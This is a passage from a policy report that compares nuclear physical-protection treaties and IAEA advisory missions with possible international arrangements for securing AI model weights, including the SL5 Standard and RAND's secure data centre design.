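The quoted passage lists the exclusions but does not name the countries behind them or give their reasons. Bunn and Steinhausler offer three plausible guesses, each introduced with "perhaps". Nuclear industries in developed countries may have resisted the cost. Some members of the European Union may not have believed that material stolen in the Congo or Colombia could threaten them. China and Russia may have feared inspections, or having to describe their practices to other governments. There is better evidence that American experts supported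 verification but could not overcome the opposition.

The IAEA's Board of Governors took up the report on 11 September 2001. It endorsed twelve principles of physical protection that the experts had approved, and welcomed ElBaradei's decision to have an amendment drafted. Bunn and Steinhausler hoped that the attacks on the United States that day would revive the idea of verification, or at least lead to a requirement that each country send the IAEA its implementing laws, so the agency could check whether national standards and inspections existed.

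International verification did not return, and the main dispute in the drafting concerned a clause exempting military forces carrying out their official duties. One explanation was that the clause would protect soldiers from liability if they damaged a nuclear plant while defending it, but some states feared that it would let armies attack civilian plants with impunity. China helped end the deadlock in early 2005 by proposing a compromise. The adopted text keeps the exemption and adds that nothing in the Convention authorises force against peaceful nuclear facilities.

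The states parties adopted the Amendment by consensus on 8 July 2005. Two-thirds of them then had to ratify it, which took almost eleven years. Herbach and Pitts-Kiefer (2015) note that the United States, which had wanted the strongest version, submitted its ratification only in July 2015. The Amendment entered into force on 8 May 2016, more than sixteen years after the first expert meeting. An AI treaty that moved at the same pace from a first meeting in late 2026 would take effect in 2043.

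### What the amended Convention requires

The IAEA's *Amendment to the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material* (2006) states in Fundamental Principle A that responsibility for physical protection within a state "rests entirely with that State". The same words appear in Article 2, among the treaty's main rules.

Each party's duties are real but general. It must have laws and regulations on physical protection and a competent authority to apply them. It must aim to prevent theft and sabotage, to find missing material quickly and to limit the radiation released by any sabotage. It must also apply the twelve principles "insofar as is reasonable and practicable". Under these principles, a state should license its nuclear operators, inspect them and punish violations effectively. Its regulator should be independent of any body that promotes nuclear energy. The state should base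 the level of protection on its own assessment of the threat.

The treaty therefore makes each state responsible for setting, reviewing and enforcing its own protection rules. The Arms Control Association found no provisions to verify that states do this and no penalties if they don't. The table compares the ideas the experts excluded in 2001 with the closest current arrangements.

| Idea excluded in 2001 | Nearest thing in the present arrangements |
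|---|---|
| Reports on how each state protects its material | A duty to inform the IAEA, as the treaty's depositary, of the laws and regulations that give effect to the Convention |
| Peer review of each state | Conferences that review the treaty as a whole, and advisory missions that a state may invite |
| Mandatory use of INFCIRC/225 | A line in the preamble recognising that international recommendations can provide guidance |
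| International oversight | Inspections and sanctions by the state itself |
| Rules for military material | A line in the preamble expressing the understanding that states guard it stringently |

The reporting duty is the only one of these under which states regularly send information to the IAEA, and Herbach and Pitts-Kiefer considered it underused in 2015. The laws a state reports also don't show whether its sites are secure, because a government can have an excellent law and employ too few inspectors to apply it.

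States have been more willing to join this treaty than they were to accept oversight. By February 2024, the original Convention had 164 parties and the Amendment had 135 (Case Lackner, 2024, *Next Steps for the Amendment to the Convention on the Physical Protection*). Many of them needed help to meet even the treaty's general duties. In the year to June 2025, the IAEA helped 13 countries with their nuclear security laws and regulations and completed five missions of its physical protection advisory service, IPPAS, all at the states' request. The IAEA's *Nuclear Security Report 2025* (2025) repeats that responsibility for nuclear security rests entirely with the state.

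### The 2022 review conference

Parties to the Amendment held their first review conference in Vienna from 28 March to 1 April 2022. The Arms Control Association's *States Review Nuclear Security Treaty* (2022) reports that 106 of the 129 parties sent representatives. The parties agreed on an outcome document by consensus, an achievement a few weeks after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

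The conference did not reopen the bargain of 2001. Case Lackner recalls that most parties had shown little interest in another amendment from the start of preparations. In the preparatory papers, the IAEA (2022) recorded that the exercise should not be considered "a peer review or an assessment of each Party". States could describe their own practice in national statements, with due regard for confidentiality. On new threats, the participants noted "technological developments in general" but did not name AI or drones.

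A majority of the parties asked for a second conference, which is planned for 5 to 9 April 2027 (Neakrase 2025, *A Roadmap to the 2027 A/CPPNM Review Conference*). Proposals for improving it are still cautious, more than twenty years after the expert report. Case Lackner would like regional groups of states to discuss their difficulties in applying the treaty, but adds that organisers would need to stress that no one was reviewing individual states.

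### Military material and military models

The Convention's protection rules also leave out military material, which is most of the material that could make a bomb. Herbach and Pitts-Kiefer put the military share of the world's weapons-usable nuclear material at 83 per cent in 2015. Stocks of this size change slowly, so military material probably still makes up the large majority.

Some states tried from the start to include military material in the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material. In the negotiations of 1977 to 1979, they argued that criminals would find it at least as attractive as civilian material. Other states refused to consider including it, and the compromise was a paragraph about it in the preamble. Herbach and Pitts-Kiefer argue that the parties could at least discuss military material at a review conference, since the conference may consider the preamble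 too. Such a discussion would not create a duty to protect the material.

How much this gap matters depends on how well the exempt material is guarded. Suppose military material makes up 83 per cent of the total and every kilogram is equally likely to be stolen. A treaty that halved the risk to civilian material would then cut the total risk by only 8.5 per cent. If a kilogram of civilian material were five times as likely to be stolen as a kilogram of military material, the treaty would cut the total risk by about 25 per cent. Armies may well guard their plutonium better than research reactors do, but the Convention gives other countries no way to check.

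An AI agreement limited to civilian systems could have a similar gap, though probably a smaller one for now. Governments produced most of the world's bomb material for their own weapons, whereas private companies have trained the leading AI models. A civilian agreement could therefore cover many of the most valuable weights, including those of unreleased models. But it would miss versions that companies or governments had adapted for intelligence work, cyberattacks or weapons, which may be the most sensitive.

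The gap could also widen if the US government built and owned the most secure data centres, as Nevo has suggested, because the best models might then move into a national security programme and out of the agreement. A government that disliked inspection would have a reason to move its models there whether or not doing so made them more secure.

Copying makes a military exemption harder to limit for AI than for uranium. A kilogram of uranium can be in only one place at a time, but a company can run a model in its commercial data centres and give the same weights to a defence ministry. A thief who stole the ministry's copy would have the same weights that the agreement protected at the company. The Convention excludes military material and any nuclear facility that contains it. Under a similar clause for AI, one military model could exempt a whole data centre, including the civilian models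 stored there.

### A political bargain or a practical necessity

The main argument for keeping physical protection national is the need for secrecy. An attacker can learn much more from a description of a site's alarms and guards than from the amount of plutonium inside. Most countries keep their protection practices confidential, so the experts who began meeting in 1999 had little information about how other states guarded their material. A state also needs its own police and soldiers to stop an armed raid, because IAEA inspectors cannot do so.

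These are good reasons for states to do the guarding, and they justify some caution about letting outsiders examine it. They do not explain everything the experts excluded. INFCIRC/225 is a public document, so a government reveals no secrets by considering it, and reports need not be detailed enough to help a thief. The United States had a great deal of nuclear material and many secrets, yet its experts supported verification. Cost and sovereignty explain the broader refusals better than secrecy does, though there is little evidence about individual governments' motives.

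States have also accepted more international involvement when it suited them. They found domestic rules unacceptable in 1979 but adopted them by consensus in 2005. Bunn, Holgate and colleagues note that more than 30 states have made a political commitment, in INFCIRC/869, to periodic peer reviews of their nuclear security. They would hardly have volunteered if outside review were inherently too dangerous. In Europe, counting nuclear material and guarding it are also less sharply separated. The European Commission (2006) concluded that the amended Convention had direct implications for the safeguards system under the Euratom Treaty, Europe's own nuclear agreement.

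National responsibility is also compatible with some outside scrutiny. Brill and Bernhard (2024) accept that each nation is ultimately responsible for its nuclear activities, but argue that other countries have a "justifiable interest" in how it secures them, because carelessness in one country can harm people in another. On this view, a state could keep its guards, secrets and legal authority and still owe other countries some evidence that its security works.

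The nuclear precedent is therefore weak evidence that an AI agency could not set a common standard or receive general reports on how states apply it, but stronger evidence that states will resist both. Site inspections face the practical problem of secrecy as well as political resistance. Hatz describes a 2024 study by Ding of American cooperation with Russia and China on nuclear safety and security. Ding found that sharing the more complex technologies required close technical cooperation and a high degree of trust, because each side risked exposing sensitive information. Securing model weights is at least as complex, and the United States and China have little trust in each other.

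Nuclear negotiators had public evidence that protection had failed. Police had seized stolen uranium in several countries, and reports of smuggling helped persuade the experts that the treaty had to cover nuclear material in domestic storage. Theft of model weights leaves less public evidence, so pressure for a stronger agreement may build slowly even if thefts are common.

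## How an IAEA physical protection advisory mission works

States ruled out compulsory peer review of their physical protection in 2001, but dozens have invited foreign experts to review it through the International Physical Protection Advisory Service (IPPAS). The IAEA created IPPAS in 1995 after a series of nuclear smuggling cases. An IPPAS mission is the closest thing nuclear security has to an international inspection of fences, guards and computers. The host government decides whether the mission happens, what it covers, who takes part and who may read the report.

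### From the request to the team's arrival

The procedure below comes from the IAEA's *International Physical Protection Advisory Service (IPPAS) Guidelines* (2014). A mission takes place only if a government writes to the agency's Division of Nuclear Security to request one. The government also names an official as its contact. The final report usually follows nine to twelve months later. *International Nuclear Security Peer Reviews* (Nilsson, Bernhard and Jorant, 2016) estimates that the whole process, including early planning, takes up to a year and a half. Nilsson once directed the IAEA's nuclear security office.

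The IAEA assigns a staff member to organise the mission and, with the host's consent, picks an expert from a member state to lead it. Three or four months before the mission, the two travel to the host country to agree with the government which subjects the team will review, which sites it will visit and whom it will interview. Because the host must agree to the scope, a government can keep a badly protected site off the list.

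The rest of the team, usually five to nine people in all, comes mostly from regulators and other security bodies in member states. The IAEA proposes the experts and sends their details to the host, which must confirm them before the agency invites them. For its 2024 mission, Romania accepted experts from eight countries, including Germany, Hungary, Britain and the United States, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *International experts assess Romania's nuclear security*. Zimbabwe's team the same year had seven members. According to Nuclear Engineering International, Kouame Remi Adjoumani of Côte d'Ivoire led it, and one of the experts came from Zambia, which had hosted a mission a year earlier.

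Experts from rival states sometimes serve on the same mission. Nuclear Engineering International reports that in December 2025 a British inspector led a mission to Bangladesh that included a Russian and an American. The team visited the Rooppur nuclear power plant, where Russia is building the reactors, so a Russian expert would have learned less there than at a plant of another design. The case shows that rivals can cooperate on a review in a third country, but it is weak evidence that either would let the other's experts into its own sites.

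At least a month before the mission, the host sends the team a package of documents in English. It covers the country's security laws, the regulator's powers and staffing, its inspection practices, and public information about the sites. The host shares sensitive documents only once the team is in the country. The IAEA also encourages the host to assess itself beforehand, using the sample questions in the guidelines. This preparation may account for some of a mission's benefit, since officials who find an obvious gap have a good reason to close it before the foreign team arrives.

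### Two weeks in the host country

A mission normally lasts ten working days. The team reads documents, interviews officials and operators, and watches how people protect material in practice. With the host's agreement, it may also watch guards rehearse their emergency plans or national inspectors at work. The IAEA calls the interviews "possibly the most important part" and warns experts not to turn them into interrogations. In Zimbabwe, the team met the radiation regulator, the president's office and several ministries, including defence and health. In Romania, the team visited the Cernavoda nuclear power plant and the Pitesti fuel plant.

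The experts compare their findings each day. They write technical notes on their assigned subjects, and the whole team reviews these notes before they go into the report.

The host also decides how much sensitive information to release. The IAEA warns that a team may not have the time or access to judge whether a site's protection would work. The team may not see, for example, the design basis threat (the state's usually secret description of the attackers a site must withstand) or the figures for how long barriers would delay an intruder.

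Suppose a site's barriers would hold thieves for eight minutes after the first alarm, but its guards need ten minutes to arrive, so its protection would fail. A team without either number could still check that the operator measures both times, compares them and runs exercises, but it could miss the two-minute gap. A mission is therefore better at judging how a country tests its protection than at judging the protection itself. The IAEA acknowledges this limit, describing a mission as "not a regulatory inspection or an audit against set codes and standards".

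### Findings, report and follow-up

The team sorts its findings into three grades:

- A *recommendation* is an improvement the host should make. It must rest on the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material and its Amendment, on a related code for radioactive sources, or on the IAEA's top two levels of security guidance.
- A *suggestion* is a further improvement for the host to consider. It rests on the IAEA's more detailed guides or on good practice in other countries.
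- A *good practice* is something the host does so well that other countries could copy it.

A finding's grade therefore depends partly on which document supports it. The team could grade a dangerous weakness as a suggestion if only a detailed guide addresses it.

Before leaving, the team goes through a working draft with the host's officials, who can correct misunderstandings and discuss the wording. The officials must also approve any photograph or diagram. The team leader then presents a draft report at an exit meeting. The host has four weeks to comment before the IAEA completes the final version. This review catches mistakes, but it also gives the host a chance to soften criticism. Outsiders see neither the draft nor the final report, so they cannot tell how often that happens.

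The IAEA gives the host one copy of the report and keeps another, which it classifies as highly confidential. Team members sign a promise of secrecy and return or destroy sensitive notes when the mission ends. The agency may not share any part of the report without the host's express permission. The host decides which findings to act on.

The IAEA recommends a follow-up mission, ideally three to five years later, to review what the host has done. The host must request this mission too. Switzerland hosted a mission in 2018 and a 12-day follow-up that the agency had scheduled for late 2023. Nuclear Engineering International reports that the follow-up covered all five IPPAS subjects, including radioactive material. In the IAEA's 2023 article *International Physical Protection Advisory Service*, Bernard Stauffer of the Swiss nuclear inspectorate said he wanted advice "in those areas where we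 are still working on improvements". He also recommended treating a mission as a challenge to the national system "but not as a grading". A follow-up like this is partly a check on old findings and partly a new review of the host's choosing.

### The five modules

The subjects come as modules, and a host may request one, several or all of them.

| Module | What the team reviews |
|---|---|
| 1. National regime | Laws, the regulator, licensing, threat assessment, and cooperation among police, customs and intelligence agencies |
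| 2. Nuclear facility | A site's security plan, staff checks, alarms, barriers and armed response |
| 3. Transport | Security plans for shipments, and how guards would detect, delay and stop an attack on the way |
| 4. Radioactive material | Protection of radioactive sources, such as those in hospitals and industry, including the relevant laws and transport |
| 5. Information and computer security | Sensitive information, and the computers that support physical protection, safety and the accounts of nuclear material |

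The IAEA advises new hosts to begin with Module 1. Module 4 stands alone, so it suits countries that have radioactive sources but no nuclear material. A sixth module, on accounting for nuclear material, was still in development in May 2025, according to the IAEA's *Strengthening Global Nuclear Security Through IPPAS Missions* (2025).

### Computer security

Module 5, which covers computer security, is the part of IPPAS closest to protecting model weights. The IAEA began work on it in 2011, and a mission to Britain later that year was the first to review computer security. The IAEA added the module to the programme in 2012, according to its 2023 brochure *International Physical Protection Advisory Service (IPPAS)*.

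The team reviews both the government and the plant. It asks the government whether the design basis threat includes hackers, whether the regulator sets rules for computer security, whether the regulator's inspectors are trained to check compliance, and who would help a plant during an attack. At the plant, it looks at systems such as alarms, cameras, door controls and the database behind staff badges.

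For the badge database, the guidelines suggest asking where the machine is, whether it appears on the plant's inventory, who administers it and which staff can reach it from outside. The team would ask how quickly the plant cancels the account of someone who leaves, and what rules apply to laptops and memory sticks brought into the room. It would also ask who holds the encryption keys, and how the plant tests a supplier's software before and after installation. Finally, it would compare the network diagram with the actual equipment, which could reveal a forgotten connection.

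Nearly all of these questions would apply to an AI company. RAND's list of ways to steal weights also includes stolen passwords, compromised suppliers and dishonest staff, and a reviewer can learn a good deal about each without seeing the weights.

The module contains a long list of questions, but the IAEA writes that it "is not intended to be a comprehensive review of the facility's computer security". The team itself only reads, interviews and observes. It asks whether the plant looks for weaknesses, for example by hiring people to attack its systems, so it could discover that a plant has never commissioned such a test. It would probably miss an unknown software flaw that a competent test had also missed, and leading state services rely on such flaws.

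A hacker who switches off a nuclear plant's alarms still has to enter the building and carry the uranium out past guards who may notice, but one who breaks into the machines holding a model's weights faces no such physical barrier to taking them. The module covers data leaving a plant's systems and treats stolen information as a possible aid to a later attack. But copying the weights would be the whole attack, so a review that missed one weakness could do more harm through false reassurance than it would at a plant.

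The grading rule is another limitation. The IAEA's recommendations in INFCIRC/225 cover computers in general terms, stating that operators should protect them against compromise in line with the threat assessment. The detailed questions in Module 5 come from technical guides, international standards and industry practice. The team is therefore likely to grade much of its specific advice on computers as suggestions. Reviewers of AI companies would have the same difficulty if governments agreed only on general principles.

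### Which countries have hosted missions

The first missions went to Bulgaria and Slovenia in 1996, and the hundredth went to Zambia in 2023. By then teams had visited 60 countries and the IAEA's laboratories at Seibersdorf in Austria. Of the 100 missions, 60 went to Europe, 18 to Asia and the Pacific, 11 to Africa, nine to Latin America and the Caribbean, and two to North America.

The IAEA has not given an exact total since, saying only in 2025 that missions had gone to "more than 60 countries". Later missions to the Netherlands, Switzerland, the United States, Japan, Rwanda, Romania, Zimbabwe and Bangladesh bring the number of missions to at least 108 by the end of 2025.

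The pace of missions has barely changed in three decades. Nilsson and colleagues counted 74 by October 2016, an average of 3.6 a year. The next 26 took about seven years, or 3.7 a year, although the pandemic must have prevented some. Demand from governments has not grown much since world leaders began discussing peer review at summits.

Nuclear-armed states have also taken part. Nilsson and colleagues record that by late 2016 France, Britain and the United States had hosted missions and China had requested one, which took place in 2017. Of the five nuclear-weapon states recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty, only Russia had neither hosted nor requested a mission by late 2016. The tally does not cover the four nuclear-armed states outside the treaty. India, Israel and Pakistan belong to the IAEA and could request a mission, but North Korea is not a member.

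The United States hosted another mission from 26 February to 8 March 2024. The IAEA (2024) reports that a nine-person team, invited by the Department of Energy and its nuclear security agency, visited a reactor facility at Sandia National Laboratories in New Mexico. Sandia's main work is engineering nuclear weapons. The American government was willing to admit foreign experts to one building on this highly secret site, but it chose the building and approved the experts. The visit is an encouraging precedent for reviewing AI companies that do some secret work, though less so if the reviewers are meant to choose where to look.

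### Whether missions improve security

The IAEA writes that missions "have led to tangible improvements in nuclear security systems worldwide", but gives no figures. Individual hosts provide better evidence. Finland hosted missions in 2009, 2012 and 2022, and Petteri Tiippana, who heads its nuclear regulator, wrote that the government was using the latest findings to revise the Nuclear Energy Act. This is a concrete result, but his statement appears in an IAEA brochure promoting the service, and the IAEA would be unlikely to quote an unhappy host there.

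Follow-up missions could provide systematic evidence, because the team checks whether the host has addressed each earlier finding, what has changed and whether protection as a whole has improved. Only 22 of the first 100 missions were follow-ups. A later full mission can do some of the same checking, but many hosts have probably never had a foreign team return to see what they did with its advice. Where a team has returned, its conclusions are as secret as the original report.

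The public knows more about what hosts do well than about their weaknesses. Since 2016 the IAEA has kept a database of good practices, which held 532 entries in 2023. Only government-designated officials can use it, but the agency has published 100 of the entries with the countries' names removed. They range from substantial measures, such as an annual budget for a group studying insider threats, to modest ones, such as a pack of playing cards printed with 52 safety and security tips. One plant promptly disables the badges of staff on sick leave. The agency has published no matching list of weaknesses, so readers cannot tell how many plants fail to disable such badges promptly.

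Nilsson and colleagues found that the Netherlands, Hungary and Canada had been more open and had published the mission results on their national regulation. Findings about particular sites are harder to publish safely, but these examples suggest that governments keep findings about laws and regulators secret more from habit than from need, since most of that information is already public.

Without the mission reports, outsiders cannot check how many recommendations teams make, how serious they are, what share hosts carry out, or whether sites do better in tests afterwards. Comparing hosts with other countries would not show whether missions work either, because governments that invite foreign critics probably take security more seriously to begin with. Their sites might be better protected even if the missions achieved nothing.

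Holgate (2025), in *Sustaining Attention on the Security of Nuclear Materials*, judges that the field has been in "a phase of regression" since the summits of world leaders on nuclear security ended in 2016. Missions continued throughout that period and evidently did not prevent the decline, but it might have been worse without them. The overall state of nuclear security therefore does not show whether the missions are effective.

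Missions probably help governments that already want to improve. Foreign experts notice things that insiders have stopped seeing, and a minister may find money for a problem once an international team has written it down. There is much weaker evidence that missions make a site able to stop a capable attacker, because the teams often lack the information to judge that.

The IAEA could be more open with little downside. With the hosts' consent, it could publish the number of recommendations under each module and the share that follow-up teams found complete, without naming any country. Nilsson and colleagues propose sharing results anonymously in this way. A similar service for AI would benefit from getting participants' consent to such statistics at the start, though keeping them anonymous would be harder with only a handful of frontier companies.

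### The 2014 pledge and proposals for regular missions

At the 2014 Nuclear Security Summit, 35 states pledged to host peer reviews "periodically", rather than only when they chose to invite a team. Each state also promised to assess itself, act on what the reviewers recommend, meet the intent of the IAEA's security recommendations and employ competent people. The Netherlands sent the joint statement to the IAEA that October, and the agency circulated it as INFCIRC/869.

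Some of the subscribers have many secrets to protect. The White House's *Update on Joint Statement on Strengthening Nuclear Security Implementation (INFCIRC 869)* lists France, Israel, Britain and the United States as subscribers, and says Jordan became the 36th in November 2015. Switzerland joined in February 2020, according to the IAEA's *Communication Received from the Kingdom of the Netherlands* (2014).

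The pledge is political and its wording is loose. "Periodically" could mean every four years or every fifteen, and the White House described the reviews as voluntary. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Guide for Implementation and Building Confidence* recommends that governments show they are keeping the pledge by publishing the main findings of each review, with sensitive details removed, and then reporting regularly on their progress. This would give their neighbours something to check, which the pledge alone does not.

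Nilsson and colleagues want states to invite a mission about every five years, but they don't propose making missions compulsory. They also recommend that governments study how international aviation audits work, create a certificate for reviewers and agree on a common process for giving reviewers security clearance.

Their plan would need about 20 missions a year. Ten would go to countries with nuclear facilities (there are at least 56 such countries), and ten to countries that have only strong radioactive sources. The IAEA completed five missions in the year to June 2025, a quarter of that number. The supply of experts is also a constraint. With seven people on each team, 20 missions would fill 140 places a year, which is about the total number of experts who served on missions between 1996 and 2014. A mission takes about three weeks of each expert's time, usually away from a job in their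 home country.

Because there are more than 700 candidate facilities, the plan would have the IAEA concentrate on national laws and regulators and visit sites mainly as examples. National authorities would do most of the detailed site reviews. This is a sensible use of scarce experts, but the IAEA would learn less about the places a thief would attack. AI has far fewer developers to review, so a comparable service could spend longer at each one.

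The argument for making missions compulsory is that an invitation-only service misses the countries that most need a visit. A government that knows its sites are poorly guarded, or does not care, can choose not to invite a mission. The usual objection is sovereignty, which defeated peer review in 2001. A more practical objection is that officials may speak frankly now because nobody can use the report against them. If a bad report could bring penalties or public embarrassment, they would have reason to show the team less.

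Making missions compulsory would also achieve little by itself. Under current rules, a government required to host one could still offer its best site, withhold the design basis threat, reject the most demanding experts and keep the report secret. For a mission to reveal much about an unwilling host, reviewers would need some say over which sites and documents they see, and someone outside the host government would have to receive the findings.

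## Setting a common security standard for weights

Reviewers of AI companies, like IPPAS teams, would need a detailed standard to judge sites against, so someone has to write one before reviews or enforcement can begin.

A security standard specifies which attacker a site must resist, which measures would stop that attacker, and what evidence will show that the measures work. Suppose the attacker is an employee who takes a bribe to copy a model's weights. The standard might then require two people to approve every copy. As evidence, a reviewer could accept a signed statement from the company, read the access logs, or ask one employee to try to copy a file alone. If the attacker is instead a foreign intelligence service that can recruit two employees, the same measure fails, even though the company still complies and its logs show two approvals for every copy.

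### The design basis threat

In nuclear security, a state's design basis threat describes the attackers to plan for, typically including their number, weapons, vehicles, training and hacking ability, and any help from insiders. The operator designs the site's protection to defeat those attackers, and the regulator tests the protection against them.

Governments usually keep the details of the threats that sites must defend against secret. American regulations outline the threat for nuclear power plants, including well-trained attackers, an insider, a vehicle bomb and a cyberattack, but the regulator withholds the numbers. If attackers knew a plant had prepared for six people, they could bring ten. The details also draw on intelligence, so publishing them could reveal what a government knows about particular groups.

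States require sites to defend against different threats because they face different enemies and divide the work of defence differently between government and operator. A government whose soldiers can reach a site in ten minutes can require less of the operator than one whose soldiers need an hour. American regulations don't require nuclear power plants to defend themselves against an enemy state, because that is the government's job. A single worldwide definition of the threat would therefore be too weak for some sites and needlessly expensive for others. The IAEA recommends that each state define its own.

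RAND's five attacker classes already work as a public, general version of a design basis threat for AI, because they name no country or technique. An international standard could specify which class to defend against, and each government could privately tell its companies which groups to expect and how they operate.

The American exemption for attacks by enemy states would be harder to copy. SL4 and SL5 address attacks by foreign intelligence services, so a common standard would have to settle where a company's duty ends and its government's begins. If negotiators followed the nuclear rule, companies would be responsible for security up to roughly SL3 and governments for the rest. The security of the most valuable weights would then depend on how much help each government chose to give.

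### The SL5 Standard

The SL5 Standard for AI Security, published in May 2026 and updated in June, is a detailed attempt to turn RAND's highest security level into requirements. According to the SL5 Task Force's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, about 50 people from AI companies, data centre operators, chip suppliers and government contribute. The group began as a project of the Institute for Security and Technology, an American non-profit. It wants American labs to be able to switch to SL5 within three to six months of deciding to.

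The standard builds on SP 800-53, a catalogue of security measures, or controls, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Many controls contain blanks. One control, for example, requires tests of whether data can leak out, but each organisation decides how often to run them. An "overlay" fills in some of these blanks and adds guidance for a particular use. The SL5 overlay covers 43 controls in 10 families.

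This first version is deliberately incomplete. It concentrates on buildings, hardware and staff, because developers need to start on those now if they want the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029. A company can often change its software in days, but it can't add a security feature to a finished chip.

*Data Center Security Standards for AI*, from the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, also recommends using a proven baseline such as NIST's until an AI-specific standard exists. This saves work, and American auditors already know NIST's catalogue.

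One control limits how fast data can leave the isolated network that holds the weights. Hardware enforces the limit, so it works even if nobody notices the theft. At one megabyte a second, stealing a two-terabyte model would take 23 days. At 100 kilobytes a second, it would take about 230 days, and the developer might have a better model by then.

The thief can cut the 230 days to about 58 by compressing the weights so that each number takes up a quarter of the space. The limit on outgoing data also restricts the developer's own use of the model. Text takes roughly four bytes per token, so 100 kilobytes a second carries about 25,000 tokens a second, which is ample for a research team but far too little for a service with millions of users. The standard suggests processing results inside the isolated network and sending out only what people need.

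It leaves the limit to each developer because the right figure depends on the model's size and the expected attacker. An inspector could easily measure the actual rate but would have no agreed number to compare it with. For international use, negotiators could fix the minimum time a theft must take instead of the rate, so that developers with different models could meet the same requirement.

Another control guards against bribed or coerced employees by requiring two authorised people to approve any operation on the weights. At least one must belong to a small group of specially vetted custodians. The system can split a cryptographic key between the two, so that neither can act alone. An inspector could test this control without seeing the weights by asking a custodian to attempt an operation without a second approval.

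The chip requirements deal with hackers who take over the ordinary computer, or host, that feeds data to an AI chip. The chip must block the host from reading its protected memory, encrypt what it sends to other chips and reject software without an approved signature. It must also support remote attestation, in which the chip uses a key built in at the factory to sign a record of its configuration. A distant reviewer can check the signature and confirm that the chip started with approved software. This could spare an international agency some visits, but the reviewer has to trust the chipmaker, and China and the United States might not trust attestations from each other's chips.

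The standard is weaker on independent verification. It lets a company's chief security officer or site security manager certify the secure buildings, and the task force lists the value of such self-certification as an open question. A company under pressure to open a data centre on time has an obvious reason to approve the building.

### Adopting American rules abroad

The SL5 Standard relies heavily on documents that the American government wrote to protect its own secrets. For secure areas, it uses the intelligence community's construction rules for rooms that hold highly classified information, and for cables, an instruction from the Committee on National Security Systems. Both are on official public websites, so engineers anywhere can read and apply them.

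The rules on electronic emissions are harder to obtain in full. Computers give off faint signals that can reveal what they are processing, and the US government calls its protection against this TEMPEST. The NSA has released its main TEMPEST test requirements only with the emission limits and test procedures blacked out. The SL5 Standard cites privately hosted copies of those requirements and of an NSA specification for shielded enclosures. It does give the shielding figure, a 100-decibel reduction, which lets through one ten-billionth of a signal's power. A foreign developer could therefore build the shielding but could not check its computers against the missing limits.

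The NSA's most trusted encryption devices are also restricted to the American government and its contractors. The standard requires commercial devices validated to Level 3 of FIPS 140-3, an American standard for encryption modules, and treats the NSA devices as a possible upgrade. FIPS 140-3 adopts requirements from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), so a foreign government could plausibly accept an equivalent test from its own laboratory.

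Staff checks will not transfer so easily. The standard bases its disclosure form on the one Americans complete for a security clearance, and calls for closer monitoring of people with more access. Even within the United States, the task force is unsure whether this monitoring is feasible in California and Illinois, because of their privacy laws. It is still looking for equivalent checks for employees who are not US citizens.

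An ally that already has access to American secrets could probably adopt most of the standard as it is. An international version that included China would need published emission limits, a choice of approved equipment and room for national vetting rules. The task force plans to base its complete version on the Pentagon's requirements for cloud systems holding Secret data, which would make the standard harder to adapt in this way.

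*AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft from NIST and the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found that AI data centres lack established security standards of their own. The draft covers the computers and leaves buildings, staff and supply chains to a separate effort, so it complements the SL5 Standard. It analyses threats and suggests solutions, but contains no finished set of requirements for companies to meet.

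*Lisa Thiergart, Luis Cosio, Guy (SL5 Task Force)*, a page from the research training programme MATS, lists work with NIST and AI companies on voluntary industry standards among the SL5 Task Force's projects. A detailed American standard is therefore likely to exist before any international one, and other countries may adapt it or compete with it.

### RAND's secure data centres

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers*, published in August 2026, sets out an SL5 design for data centres that do only inference, which means running a finished model. Two years earlier, RAND had judged SL5 impossible for the time being. It now considers that developers can build these centres with proven technology, and it recommends detailed design work and prototypes.

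The design divides the computers into strictly separate parts and connects them with data diodes, which let data travel in only one direction. Engineers would leave out every feature the centre does not need. For the most sensitive components, they would use formal methods, which prove mathematically that a design meets its specification. A proof covers only what the specification describes, so someone still has to check that the finished equipment matches the design.

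This security makes the centre much less flexible, because its software is fixed, its connections are limited and few people can enter. RAND recommends such a centre for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, and accepts that it will not suit general use. The centre would also leave much of the theft problem unsolved, because developers create the weights elsewhere and a thief could still attack the laboratory that trained the model.

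The design may be most useful internationally where one country hosts another's model. The two governments could agree on a building and inspect it during construction, which is easier than agreeing on how a whole company should work. But if many countries used the same design, one undiscovered flaw could expose all of them. The SL5 Standard guards against this for links between sites by requiring data to pass through two encryption devices from different suppliers.

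### Rivals as joint authors

Rival governments could write a standard together without showing each other their defences. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) proposes shared technical frameworks for securing weights, under which each developer would keep its own measures confidential. Rivals could jointly study encryption for large models, agree how protective hardware should connect to other equipment, and develop ways for a third party to confirm, without access to the weights, that security is adequate.

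Bucknall and colleagues compared four areas of cooperation: verification methods, shared protocols (including the proposed standards for weights), infrastructure and model evaluations. They considered whether each would advance dangerous AI, help a rival catch up, expose secrets or create openings for sabotage, and judged verification research and protocols less difficult than the other two. This is expert judgement about arrangements that mostly do not exist yet, but there are precedents. In the early 1960s the United States shared with the Soviet Union basic designs for locks that prevent unauthorised nuclear detonation. The early locks were simple enough to explain without giving away how the weapons worked.

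A two-person rule for weights is similarly easy to share. More detailed standards carry more risk, and Bucknall and colleagues warn that a badly designed collaboration could reveal vulnerabilities in existing systems. For example, a delegate who insisted on a clause about one type of network equipment might show rivals where to look for weaknesses.

They see little danger that shared protocols would improve a rival's AI, since the protocols would record what everyone already knows. But better security would itself help a rival. If an American expert helped Chinese companies protect their models, those models would be harder for American spies to steal. Governments may accept losing some of that access at the lower security levels but refuse to at SL5.

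Participants could also shape the standard to serve their own interests. Bucknall and colleagues note that states and companies do this in international standard-setting, and give the example of telecommunications standards that favour Chinese companies. However, they regard misuse by Chinese participants as the exception.

In a case closer to the problem of weights, the American standards agency NIST approved a method of generating random numbers in 2006, Dual_EC_DRBG, that the NSA had promoted. Two Microsoft researchers showed the next year that whoever chose the method's constants could have kept a secret means of predicting its output. NIST began withdrawing the method only after leaked documents in 2013 pointed to NSA interference. Outsiders had found the weakness quickly because the method was published, but the method stayed in the standard for years. Negotiators of an AI security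 standard would need to justify every technical constant, and each state would need the right to impose stricter rules at home.

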